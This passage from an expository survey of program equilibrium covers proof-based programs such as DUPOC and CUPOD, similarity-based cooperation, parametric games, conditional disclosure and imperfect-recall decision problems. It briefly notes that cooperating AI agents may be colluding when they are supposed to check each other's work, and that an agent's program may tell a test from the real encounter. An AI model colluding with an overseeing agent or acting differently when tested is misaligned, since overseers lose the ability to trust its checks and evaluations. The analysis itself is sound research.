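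If player 2 defects, it gets 11 if nobody responds and 8 if only one other player does, whether player 1 takes 3 from it or player 3 defects in response. If both respond, it gets 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by cooperating. Player 1 therefore has to punish the right player. If it simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may be responding to a defection by player 3. If player 1 punishes player 2 in the second case, player 3 gets 11 even though it defected first.

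Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats that count as the number of rounds already played. It then simulates all the players in each of those earlier rounds by running them with the beginning of the list removed. No simulation can go deeper than the original count, so the process ends, and each program gets a full history that shows who defected first. With a shared list, programs of this kind can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit it to.

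Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes they can achieve. The limit does not apply when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's act. The three-player game and the two firms' payoff table both have this form. In the table, a firm gets 1 if its own agent defects plus 3 if the other agent cooperates.

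### Programs that don't do what they seem to

A designer might prefer a more generous program than DUPOC. Critch and colleagues define one called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof that the other program will defect, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. If it can search only proofs of at most ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

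CUPOD never exploits another program, since it defects only against programs that it has proved will defect. Even so, two CUPODs defect against each other if *k* is large. Löb's theorem applies as before, except that this time a proof that they will defect would cause them to defect. The programs find this proof and act on it. DUPOC is more guarded, but it cooperates with itself because the only proof it acts on is a proof of cooperation.

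A third program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that, if it cooperates, the other program will too. Two CIMCICs also cooperate with each other, even though it seems that neither could decide before the other. A CIMCIC and a DUPOC cooperate as well.

These results don't depend on certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, or 90% if *q* is 95%.

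Critch and colleagues think the results may also apply to human institutions that open their rules to inspection. If two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, they could sign a statement that they will cooperate. Their own policies would make the statement true, without a contract or enforcement. Companies with a policy like CUPOD's could instead bring conflict on themselves once they understood each other well enough. This is only an analogy, because people don't form expectations by searching through formal proofs.

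### The match between DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's text produces CUPOD's, which suggests that the two programs should do opposite things. If they do, DUPOC must be the one that defects, because nobody can exploit it. This argument is not a proof because the formal system may not be symmetrical. It might, for instance, have shorter proofs about cooperation than about defection, in which case one program's search for a proof could succeed while the other's fails.

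Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a formal system they built to be symmetrical. It consists of the standard axioms for whole numbers and one more, which states that one of the two acts has the code 0 and the other has the code 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two acts throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs turns DUPOC and CUPOD into each other, so the match is the same with the players' seats reversed. But the swap must also reverse what each program does. If both cooperated, for example, the swap would show that both defect, which is a contradiction. They must therefore act differently, and since no program can exploit DUPOC, it defects while CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every *k*, and neither program can prove within its limit what the other will do.

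With *k* large, the program in each row gets these payoffs:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A firm that submits CUPOD in the hope of encouraging cooperation gets 0 against DUPOC and 1 against another CUPOD.

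### Checking the proofs by machine

Since experts often guess wrong about these programs, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the about 159,000 lines, but that doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, because the checker accepts only correct steps. People still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions describe the programs properly.

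The work exposed a mistake in the earlier paper. Critch and colleagues had defined DIMCID, a program meant to prevent exploitation, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. As an easy exercise, they asked what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. With a large enough *k*, DIMCID actually defects against every program. The statement it tries to prove is logically equivalent to "either I defect or the other program does". A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this statement and so make DIMCID defect, which is why Löb's theorem applies whatever the opponent does.

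The outcomes of some matches are still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues construct a program that cooperates with everybody except CUPOD. When it meets DUPOC, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, fails to find one and cooperates. DUPOC can confirm this only by proving that the other program's search fails, and that proof may be longer than the search limit. Whether it fits is related to an unsolved problem in logic about how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradictions. If the proof fits, both programs get 3; otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 4, and the other program gets 0.

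The same problem affects PrudentBot, which resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore gets 4 against a program that always cooperates, while DUPOC gets 3. Critch and colleagues left open whether a version with limited proofs exists, and Duclaux and colleagues showed that one does. But whether two copies of that version cooperate depends on the unsolved problem.

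Duclaux and colleagues also asked which programs would spread. They calculated all the equilibria among eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each payoff is 1 lower than here. On the scale used here, one group of equilibria has full cooperation and a payoff of 3, another has full defection and a payoff of 1, and a single equilibrium in between has a payoff of 2.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

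Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. With ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and with the original eight it was 95.9% if the unsolved problem turns out the other way. They caution that cooperation may be collusion when two AI agents are supposed to check each other's work. They also extended the model to programs that know only part of each other's text.

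### Who has to be rational

The equilibria in this model require only that each firm pursue its own profit, not that it care about the other firm or their joint payoff. If firm B has submitted DUPOC, firm A maximizes its own ex ante profit by submitting DUPOC too. This choice doesn't depend on whether the firms accept causal or evidential decision theory, because B's agent reads A's program, so A's choice of program causes B's agent to act differently. An agent that faces its copy has no such causal influence.

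The firms still have to settle on the same equilibrium. If one submits CliqueBot and the other submits DUPOC, CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, DUPOC defects because it finds no proof of cooperation, and both firms get 1. The text each program reads must also be the text that will run, because a firm that could replace its program afterwards would be back in the original game.

The programs don't have to pursue anyone's interests. Neither CliqueBot nor DUPOC refers to payoffs. If the table changed so that mutual cooperation gave each firm only 0.5, two DUPOCs would still cooperate, and both firms would be worse off than if their agents had both defected.

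DUPOC also never reconsiders whether to cooperate, as the toxin drinker can reconsider whether to drink. Once it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, it cooperates. Defecting would earn its firm 4 instead of 3, but its code doesn't compare the two payoffs. If a designer added a final step that chose the most profitable reply to the other program's act, the agent would always defect. The other DUPOC would then find no proof of cooperation and would defect too, so the firm would get 1.

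## How much must agents know about each other's policies?

Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code see all of it without error. Most agents learn less, and may get only an unreliable reading of the other side's policy, a summary of it, or nothing. Economists studying commitment were the first to encounter this problem, and their early results were discouraging.

### A slightly blurred commitment

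In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Kyle Bagwell (1995) asked what happens to a player who commits first if the other player has a small chance of misreading the commitment. In his example, A chooses S or C, B receives a signal of A's choice, and B then chooses S or C.

| | B plays S | B plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Action C is better for agent A whatever agent B does, and B does best by matching A's action. If B sees A's choice perfectly, A commits to action S, B matches it, and A gets 5. If A committed to C instead, B would match that, and A would get only 4.

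Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time and A is certain to play S. B knows this, so if the signal shows C, B concludes that the signal is wrong and plays S. But if B plays S whatever it sees, A can switch to C and get 6. So there is no equilibrium in which A is certain to play S. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both play C and A gets 4, just as if B had seen nothing. The argument works for any chance of error above zero.

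The receiver in the trust game has the same problem. A sender who is certain that the receiver will return $15 ignores any sign that it won't, so the receiver can keep the whole $30.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the advantage survives if players may randomise. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which A plays S 99% of the time. When B sees C, a genuine C and a misread S are then equally likely, so B is willing to randomise. B always plays S after seeing S, but only about 49% of the time after seeing C. This penalises C just enough to make A indifferent between S and C, and A expects 4.99. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome generally exists when the noise is small. They also gave a theory of equilibrium selection that selects this equilibrium, though both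 playing C is still an equilibrium too.

B can undo A's commitment because B is free to decide what the signal means. Programs with fixed responses lack this freedom, and they tolerate much more noise. Suppose both firms submit CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and each program misjudges whether the texts match with probability ε. Each firm expects ε from its own agent's mistaken defections and 3(1 − ε) from the other agent's cooperation, or 3 − 2ε in total. A firm that submits a defector against CliqueBot expects 1 + 3ε, because CliqueBot then cooperates only by mistake. Submitting CliqueBot is therefore better whenever ε is below 0.4. At an error rate of 10%, CliqueBot earns 2.8 and the defector earns 1.3.

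This calculation depends on how strongly one agent's cooperation responds to the other's. Cooperating costs a firm 1, and the other agent's cooperation is worth 3 to it. A firm therefore gains nothing by defecting more often if the other agent's cooperation falls by at least a third as much as its own. The same ratio gave the threshold of one third for the discount factor in repeated play and for the chance of a reply in gradual disarmament. Information about a policy supports cooperation only if it produces a response at least this large.

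### Secret contracts and invisible changes

If a contract between a principal and its agent is secret, rivals cannot respond to it. Michael Katz (1991) analysed this case in *Game-Playing Agents*. Each principal has to take its rival's behaviour as given, so it writes the contract that makes its agent respond most profitably for the principal. If the principals can steer their agents without extra cost, the game has the same equilibria as it would if the principals played it themselves.

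Secret contracts rule out cooperation through capped rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each firm would remove its agent's cap. But secrecy can help the principals. The two owners who publicly told their managers to count 70% of costs earned 288 each. With secret contracts, both owners would tell their managers to maximise profit, and each would earn 400.

There are exceptions when the agent is an imperfect stand-in for its principal. For example, an agent that dislikes risk more than its principal does may act more cautiously even under the best secret contract, and rivals can predict this without reading the contract.

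Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that see only part of each other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever act the player prefers. When both players can do this, equilibria in which neither player randomises produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

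Testing an agent's behaviour runs into this problem whenever its program can tell a test from the real encounter, just as simulating it does.

### Seeing one number

An agent may need very little information about the other's policy, provided it is the right information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent sees a single number that measures how differently the two policies make the present decision. The designers choose policies that select an action based on this number.

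In the simplest example, a designer chooses only a threshold θ. The agent cooperates if the reported difference is at most θ and defects otherwise. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each agent.

If both firms set their threshold θ to 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and each firm gets 3. If firm A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. A's agent then cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time, which raises A's payoff by 0.2. B's agent cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time, which lowers A's payoff by 0.3 and leaves A with 2.9. Raising the threshold is even worse for A, because its agent already cooperates every time and the gap makes B's agent defect sometimes.

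Lowering the threshold reduces A's cooperation twice as fast as B's, because it makes A's agent stricter and also widens the gap. B's response is enough for an equilibrium if the other agent's cooperation is worth at least twice the gain from defecting. In the payoff table, it is worth three times the gain.

Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium. At a threshold of ½, each agent cooperates half the time and each firm gets 2. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both agents always defect.

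How often the agents can cooperate also depends on the shape of the noise and on the payoffs. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and the other agent's cooperation is worth exactly twice the gain from defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the shared threshold then cannot exceed the most common noise value, so the agents cooperate at most half the time. With the payoffs used here, a similar calculation gives a limit of about 95% for each agent.

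Telling agents only a number that measures how different their policies are can support as many outcomes as letting them read each other's full code. In the proof, the number is 0 if both players have submitted the policies that the equilibrium calls for, and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part in the equilibrium if the number is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. This can support deals that favor one player, but only with an unusual measure of difference that can rate two different policies as alike and two copies of the same policy as different.

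Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider measures of difference that treat the players alike, never rate a copy of a policy as more different from it than another policy is, and carry little information when the difference is large. Under such measures, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff in symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts for each act, as in the payoff table. If one player got less, it could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Mutual defection remains possible, but the players no longer have to choose among many efficient deals that favour one side or the other.

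### Can networks learn to use the number?

Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a network had to approximate one function to cooperate and another to defect. Each network earned −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The two networks took turns learning the best response to each other.

In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. A network gains by cooperating with similar partners only if its partner already does the same, and random networks don't. When each network first learned to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

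The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but cooperated less once they trained against each other. A randomly generated network is also a poor model of an opponent that has learned to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a network trained this way may cooperate with partners that are too different from it.

In these experiments, the researchers computed the difference themselves. They suggest that in other settings a mediator could report it, or agents could see that their policies came from the same code base. Kundu and colleagues tried to produce similarity scores for five language models. They took 150 questions from each of four benchmarks and measured how often two models gave the same answers. They also asked each model to rate its similarity to another after reading the other's answers and reasoning.

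Both methods gave scores between 62% and 99%, except on a difficult test of expert knowledge, where the models agreed much less often but still rated each other as highly similar. The experimenters then told the models the scores before a Prisoner's Dilemma. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on agreement about moral choices or personality questions, but defected almost every time when the scores came from the expert test. The models were the same in each case, so their cooperation depended on which questions the experimenters had used.

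Benchmark scores also lack a feature that the threshold example depends on, which is that making an agent less cooperative automatically increases the reported difference. A firm could train a language model to defect in Prisoner's Dilemmas without changing its answers to moral or scientific questions. Its benchmark score would stay the same, so the deviation would be undetectable.

### Agents that respond to each other's parameters

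A trained network consists mostly of numerical parameters, so one network's behaviour could depend directly on another's parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple version with one parameter per agent. Firm A chooses θ_A and firm B chooses θ_B, each between −5 and 5. A's agent cooperates with probability

σ(θ_A + γθ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

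and B's agent follows the same rule with the parameters exchanged. The function σ rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals ½ when *x* is 0. The coupling γ determines how strongly each agent responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, each agent ignores it.

Both firms use gradient ascent, repeatedly moving their own parameter a small step in whichever direction increases their own payoff. Suppose both parameters start near 0. When A raises θ_A slightly, its own agent becomes a little more likely to cooperate, and the probability that B's agent cooperates rises by γ times as much. A loses 1 per unit of its own extra cooperation and gains 3 per unit of B's, so it moves towards cooperation if 3γ exceeds 1, or γ exceeds 1/3, and towards defection if γ is lower.

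For a general symmetric game, let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The threshold is

γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

provided that the denominator is positive. With a *T* of 5 instead of 4, it rises from 1/3 to 3/7. In simulations of four games, learning switched from one direction to the other close to the predicted value.

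The threshold shows which way learning starts, but learning may end at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.7, more than twice the threshold for the payoffs used here, and both firms have reached θ = 5. Both agents nearly always cooperate, so each firm gets about 3. If A then drops θ_A to −4.5 in one jump, its agent cooperates only 27% of the time while B's still cooperates 86% of the time, and A's payoff rises to about 3.32. Learning in small steps would never have found this deviation. When γ is 1.5, lowering θ_A makes B's agent defect much sooner, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

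The calculation also takes γ as given, but a designer has to build that response into the agent. Todorov and colleagues let networks learn the response rule along with their own parameters. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs, but those that started with no coupling did not reliably learn one. As with similarity scores, selfish learning can miss cooperative policies that are available.

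### Uncertain beliefs about a program

An agent may instead be unsure which program it is facing. In the partial-transparency model of Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a probability for every program that the opponent might have submitted. These probabilities depend on the opponent's actual program but need not identify it.

A program then works out what it would do against each possible opponent if it knew which one it faced. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a caution level α. For example, a program might believe that its opponent is DUPOC with probability 70% and an unconditional defector with probability 30%. If it would cooperate only with DUPOC, it cooperates at a caution level of 0.6 and defects at 0.8. DUPOC loses its protection here because, although it still proves only true statements about the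 programs on its list, it may believe it faces a cooperator when it faces a defector.

Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. They used the same eight programs as in their work on full code reading, and tried two kinds of signal. "Behavioural" signals tend to mix up programs that act alike, and "syntactic" signals tend to mix up programs with similar code. For each kind, they calculated the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution.

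Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium had mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 one had full cooperation. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 with behavioural signals and 0.07 with syntactic ones. When programs required certainty, cooperation was possible only if the signals, of either kind, revealed the opponent completely.

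Duclaux and colleagues also repeated their population simulations with these signals. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling through partial cooperation.

These numbers are for eight particular programs, and some of the outcomes depend on the answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed here, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also did not prove that more transparency always helps. It lets programs detect more deviations, but it also changes the information each program has, and therefore how it acts.

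### When the agents don't know each other's payoffs

Even a fully visible policy may not be enough if one side has private information about what the other stands to gain or lose. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses an example about war. The numbers here are added for illustration.

Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. The winner takes everything and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, but only country 2 knows which it is. A strong country 2 therefore accepts 0.6 or more, and a weak one accepts 0.2 or more.

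If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best by offering 0.2. Its expected payoff is then 0.68, compared with the 0.4 it would keep by offering 0.6. But if country 2 is strong, it refuses the offer and they go to war, which gives country 2 an expected 0.6 and country 1 an expected 0.2, and wastes the remaining 0.2.

In many games, the option to let inspectors verify one's strength is enough to reveal all the information. The strong have no reason to hide their strength, so everyone can infer that those who stay silent are weak. But in this example, the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2. Country 1 would offer 0.6 and then attack the weak point, which might take another 0.15 from country 2. Disclosure would leave country 2 with 0.45, so it prefers to fight for 0.6.

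Conditional disclosure avoids the war. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to give a strong opponent 0.7 and to leave the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, which is 0.1 more for each than fighting. Commitments without verified disclosure could not produce this deal, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.7. The inspectors would discover that it was weak.

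If country 2 could prove its strength while hiding its weak point, it would not need the condition. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that AI agents may be unable to prove one without revealing the other. An agent that shares its source code or all its parameters may reveal something that others can exploit. An agent can therefore have good reason to refuse full transparency.

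DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional devices can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Each device discloses information only to players who submitted the expected devices. If one player submits a different device, the others use the information they share with each other to punish that player.

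They also give a version in which the programs simulate each other and don't have to be exact copies. Each program checks whether the others disclose their information and keep to the deal. With a small probability ε, it cooperates or discloses after fewer checks, so the simulations end. This makes it slightly exploitable, but when ε is 0.01, a deviator can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

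### What a trained network would have to reveal

These models require different kinds of information:

| What an agent learns about the other | What cooperation requires | Possible source for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is an exact copy | Errors less than 40% of the time with the payoffs used here | Comparing the two sets of parameters |
| How differently it makes this decision | A score that rises when either policy becomes less cooperative | A mediator that tests both agents on the decision itself |
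| Its parameters | A response above one third for learning to start towards cooperation, and often more for an equilibrium | Direct access to the parameters |
| Probabilities for which program it is | From 7% of the uncertainty removed at a caution level of 0.5 to all of it at 1 | Test questions, or knowing the model family |
| Its policy and private information | Proof that it will disclose and keep to the deal | Separate modules, or inspection in a secure environment |

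Reading all of another network's parameters is the hardest of these to arrange. Oesterheld and colleagues note that at least one network would need an input as large as itself, whereas successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to read another network's parameters in this way. A similarity score avoids the problem, but someone has to compute it from the policies the agents will actually use.

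DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in modules, so that an agent could show the code for its strategy without showing the code that contains its private information. Alternatively, agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what their commitments allow, and the box would erase everything if a copy tried to send out more. Neither method guarantees that one network can interpret another's commitments, and DiGiovanni and Clifton think that independently trained networks may be unable to do so unless their developers have coordinated beforehand.

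## Can an agent choose, when it acts, what its designer would have chosen in advance?

A designer can compare whole policies before an agent runs, but the agent, when it acts, may not know which of several identical-looking situations it is in. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle in which this uncertainty alone seems to make a man abandon his best plan, although nobody else is involved and his goals never change.

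### The absent-minded driver

A man driving home at night will come to two exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, which is worth 1. He is so absent-minded that when he sees an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

He therefore can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. He can only choose a probability *c* of continuing whenever he sees an exit. He gets home with probability *c*(1 − *c*) and reaches the motel with probability *c*², so the plan is worth 4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*², or 4*c* − 3*c*². The best choice in advance is *c* = 2/3, which is worth 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always leaving.

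Suppose he adopts this plan and then sees an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so three out of every five exits he sees are first exits. He therefore assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit, and considers switching to a new value of *c* for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first exit, the new value is worth 4*c* − 3*c*², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *c*) + *c*, or 4 − 3*c*. Weighted by his beliefs, his expected payoff is 1.6 + 1.2*c* − 1.8*c*², which is highest at *c* = 1/3. Switching appears to raise it from 1.6 to 1.8.

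This is strange because he already knew when he set out that he would see an exit. If he follows this reasoning at one exit, he will also follow it at the other, and continuing with probability 1/3 at both gets him only 1 on average. He could foresee this and revise his beliefs, then his plan, and so on. The revisions settle at *c* = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, still less than the original plan.

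The calculation is wrong because it applies the new value of *c* to later exits but not to earlier ones. When the driver is at the second exit, the calculation uses the old value for the first exit, even though he was in the same state of mind there and would have made the same switch.

### Copies of one agent

AI agents can be in the driver's position without forgetting anything. For example, a firm might run the same program on two servers and start the second copy only if the first passes the task on. If neither copy knows which one it is, each faces the driver's choice. The firm wants the first copy to continue and the second to stop, but copies with the same code and information can act differently only by chance.

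*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats such a family of copies as a single agent with imperfect recall, which means it lacks information at one point that it had at another. The paper gives several other reasons an agent might have imperfect recall. For example, a designer may make it delete private data, or another party may test a copy of it in a simulation before dealing with the real agent.

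### Which beliefs fit which decision theory

To choose when it acts, a copy needs a self-locating belief, which is a probability for each of the places where it might be. Philosophers discuss such beliefs using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. They erase her memory after each awakening, so she can't tell the awakenings apart. "Halfers" think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, because she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" think it should be 1/3, because a third of all awakenings follow heads.

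In general, thirding weights each place by how often the agent can expect to be there. Halving keeps the original probability of each complete course of events, however many times the agent wakes up in it, and splits that probability evenly among those awakenings.

The agent also needs a decision theory. A CDT driver considers changing only his present act and assumes that he follows the plan at the other exit. An EDT driver assumes that whatever he does now, he also does at the other exit. This gives four combinations, each of which leads to a different calculation. A policy is stable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it when it acts. In the driver's problem, each combination has one stable policy:

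| | Stable value of *c* | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT with thirding** | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| **EDT with halving** | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| **CDT with halving** | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| **EDT with thirding** | about 0.53 | 1.28 |

In the first row, which uses thirding, the driver is at the first exit with probability 0.6. If he continues from there and follows the plan at the next exit, his expected payoff is 2. If he continues from the second exit, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving is also worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan.

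The two successful combinations, CDT with thirding and EDT with halving, each count a policy's effects once. Under CDT, the driver considers one visit at a time, and thirding adds up the visits by weighting them by frequency. Under EDT, his choice already covers every visit, so he should count each trip once, as halving does. EDT with thirding counts the longer trips twice, and CDT with halving gives them too little weight.

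Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a policy that is best when judged in advance is always stable for an agent that combines CDT with thirding. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that the same is true of EDT with halving, and that every policy stable under EDT with halving is also stable under CDT with thirding. An agent using either combination can therefore reason from its own position and see no gain in departing from the plan its designer would have picked.

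Some philosophers don't accept these as the right beliefs. They defend 0.53 as the rational choice on the road, because the driver does learn from seeing an exit that he hasn't already turned off into the dangerous area. A driver who reasons this way would commit to 2/3 before setting out and regret it at every exit.

### Stable policies that are not the best

Even when the best policy is guaranteed to be stable, other, worse policies can be stable too. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows this with a game called Three Awakenings. A woman wakes three times, remembers nothing of the other awakenings, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times.

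Suppose she follows CDT and expects to press Right on the other two occasions. Pressing Right now gets her $100 and pressing Left gets her nothing, so always pressing Right is stable. Always pressing Left would pay $200, but it isn't stable, because pressing Right once would raise the total to $300. If she can randomise, the best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, which pays about $221 on average. That policy is also stable, as the theorem implies, but her reasoning at each awakening doesn't lead her from the $100 policy to the $221 one.

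EDT avoids this problem because it has her compare policies for all three awakenings at once, but the problem returns when she can tell some of the occasions apart. Suppose she knows whether it is Monday or Tuesday but not what she did on the other day. She gets $3 for pressing Left on both days, $1 for pressing Right on both, and nothing otherwise. On Monday, EDT treats Tuesday's choice as fixed, so if she expects to press Right on Tuesday, she presses Right on Monday too. More generally, Tewolde and colleagues describe an agent in several distinguishable situations as behaving like a team of players who all want the same thing but can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

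Conitzer also identified a class of games, called additive games, where the trap cannot occur under CDT. In these games, each act adds a separate amount to the total and doesn't affect which later choices arise. He proved that CDT with thirding always gives the best ex ante result in additive games, and that CDT with halving sometimes doesn't. For example, suppose Sleeping Beauty can pay $4 at each awakening for a ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. A halfer values the ticket at $5 and buys it. She gains $6 after heads but loses $8 after tails, because she buys twice, so she loses $1 on average. A thirder values the ticket at $3.33 and refuses.

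The payoff table for the two firms is additive as well. Suppose both firms run copies of one agent that cares about firm A's profit and doesn't know which firm it is working for. Under CDT with thirding, cooperating lowers A's profit by 1 if the agent works for A and raises it by 3 if the agent works for B. At even odds the agent cooperates, and no other policy is stable. If each copy instead cares about the profit of whichever firm it works for, cooperating lowers that profit by 1 in both cases, so a CDT agent defects. Cooperation therefore requires the copies to share a goal that doesn't depend on which firm they work for, as well as to be uncertain which firm that is.

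### How hard it is to find the best policy

A designer could avoid bad stable policies by working out the best policy beforehand, but this is often impractical. An ordinary planning problem, in which the agent never forgets anything, can be solved efficiently. With imperfect recall, finding the ex ante best policy is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even if every situation looks the same to the agent and no run lasts more than three steps. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to the best one either.

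Stable policies under CDT with thirding are easier to find. They are the policies whose ex ante payoff no small change would immediately raise, so an algorithm can look for one by repeatedly making small improvements. They can be poor policies for the same reason, since such a point may be a local maximum with a low payoff, or even a local minimum where the payoff is flat.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on 61 such problems, including some about testing agents in simulation. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy when it finishes did so only on tiny problems. Regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far, found stable policies much faster than the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. Its policies scored at least as well as theirs, but it does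 not guarantee the best policy.

The designer faces the same computational obstacle as the agent, but it can compare several stable policies and install the best one it has found. An agent that only checks whether its current policy is stable would approve any of them.

With several designers, there may be no stable arrangement. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, and she needs the two choices to match. By the second choice, she has forgotten the first. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper covers it. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices clash half the time, and she would do better to plan the same side for both. So no pair of policies for her and the goalkeeper is an equilibrium. Tossing one coin for both choices would solve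 the problem, but she wouldn't remember the result.

### An agent that may be in a test

The receiver in the trust game also needs a self-locating belief if the sender may be testing a copy of it. Suppose the sender runs one copy and passes on the $10 only if the copy returns $15. The receiver can return $15 or keep everything, and it cares only about its designer's money.

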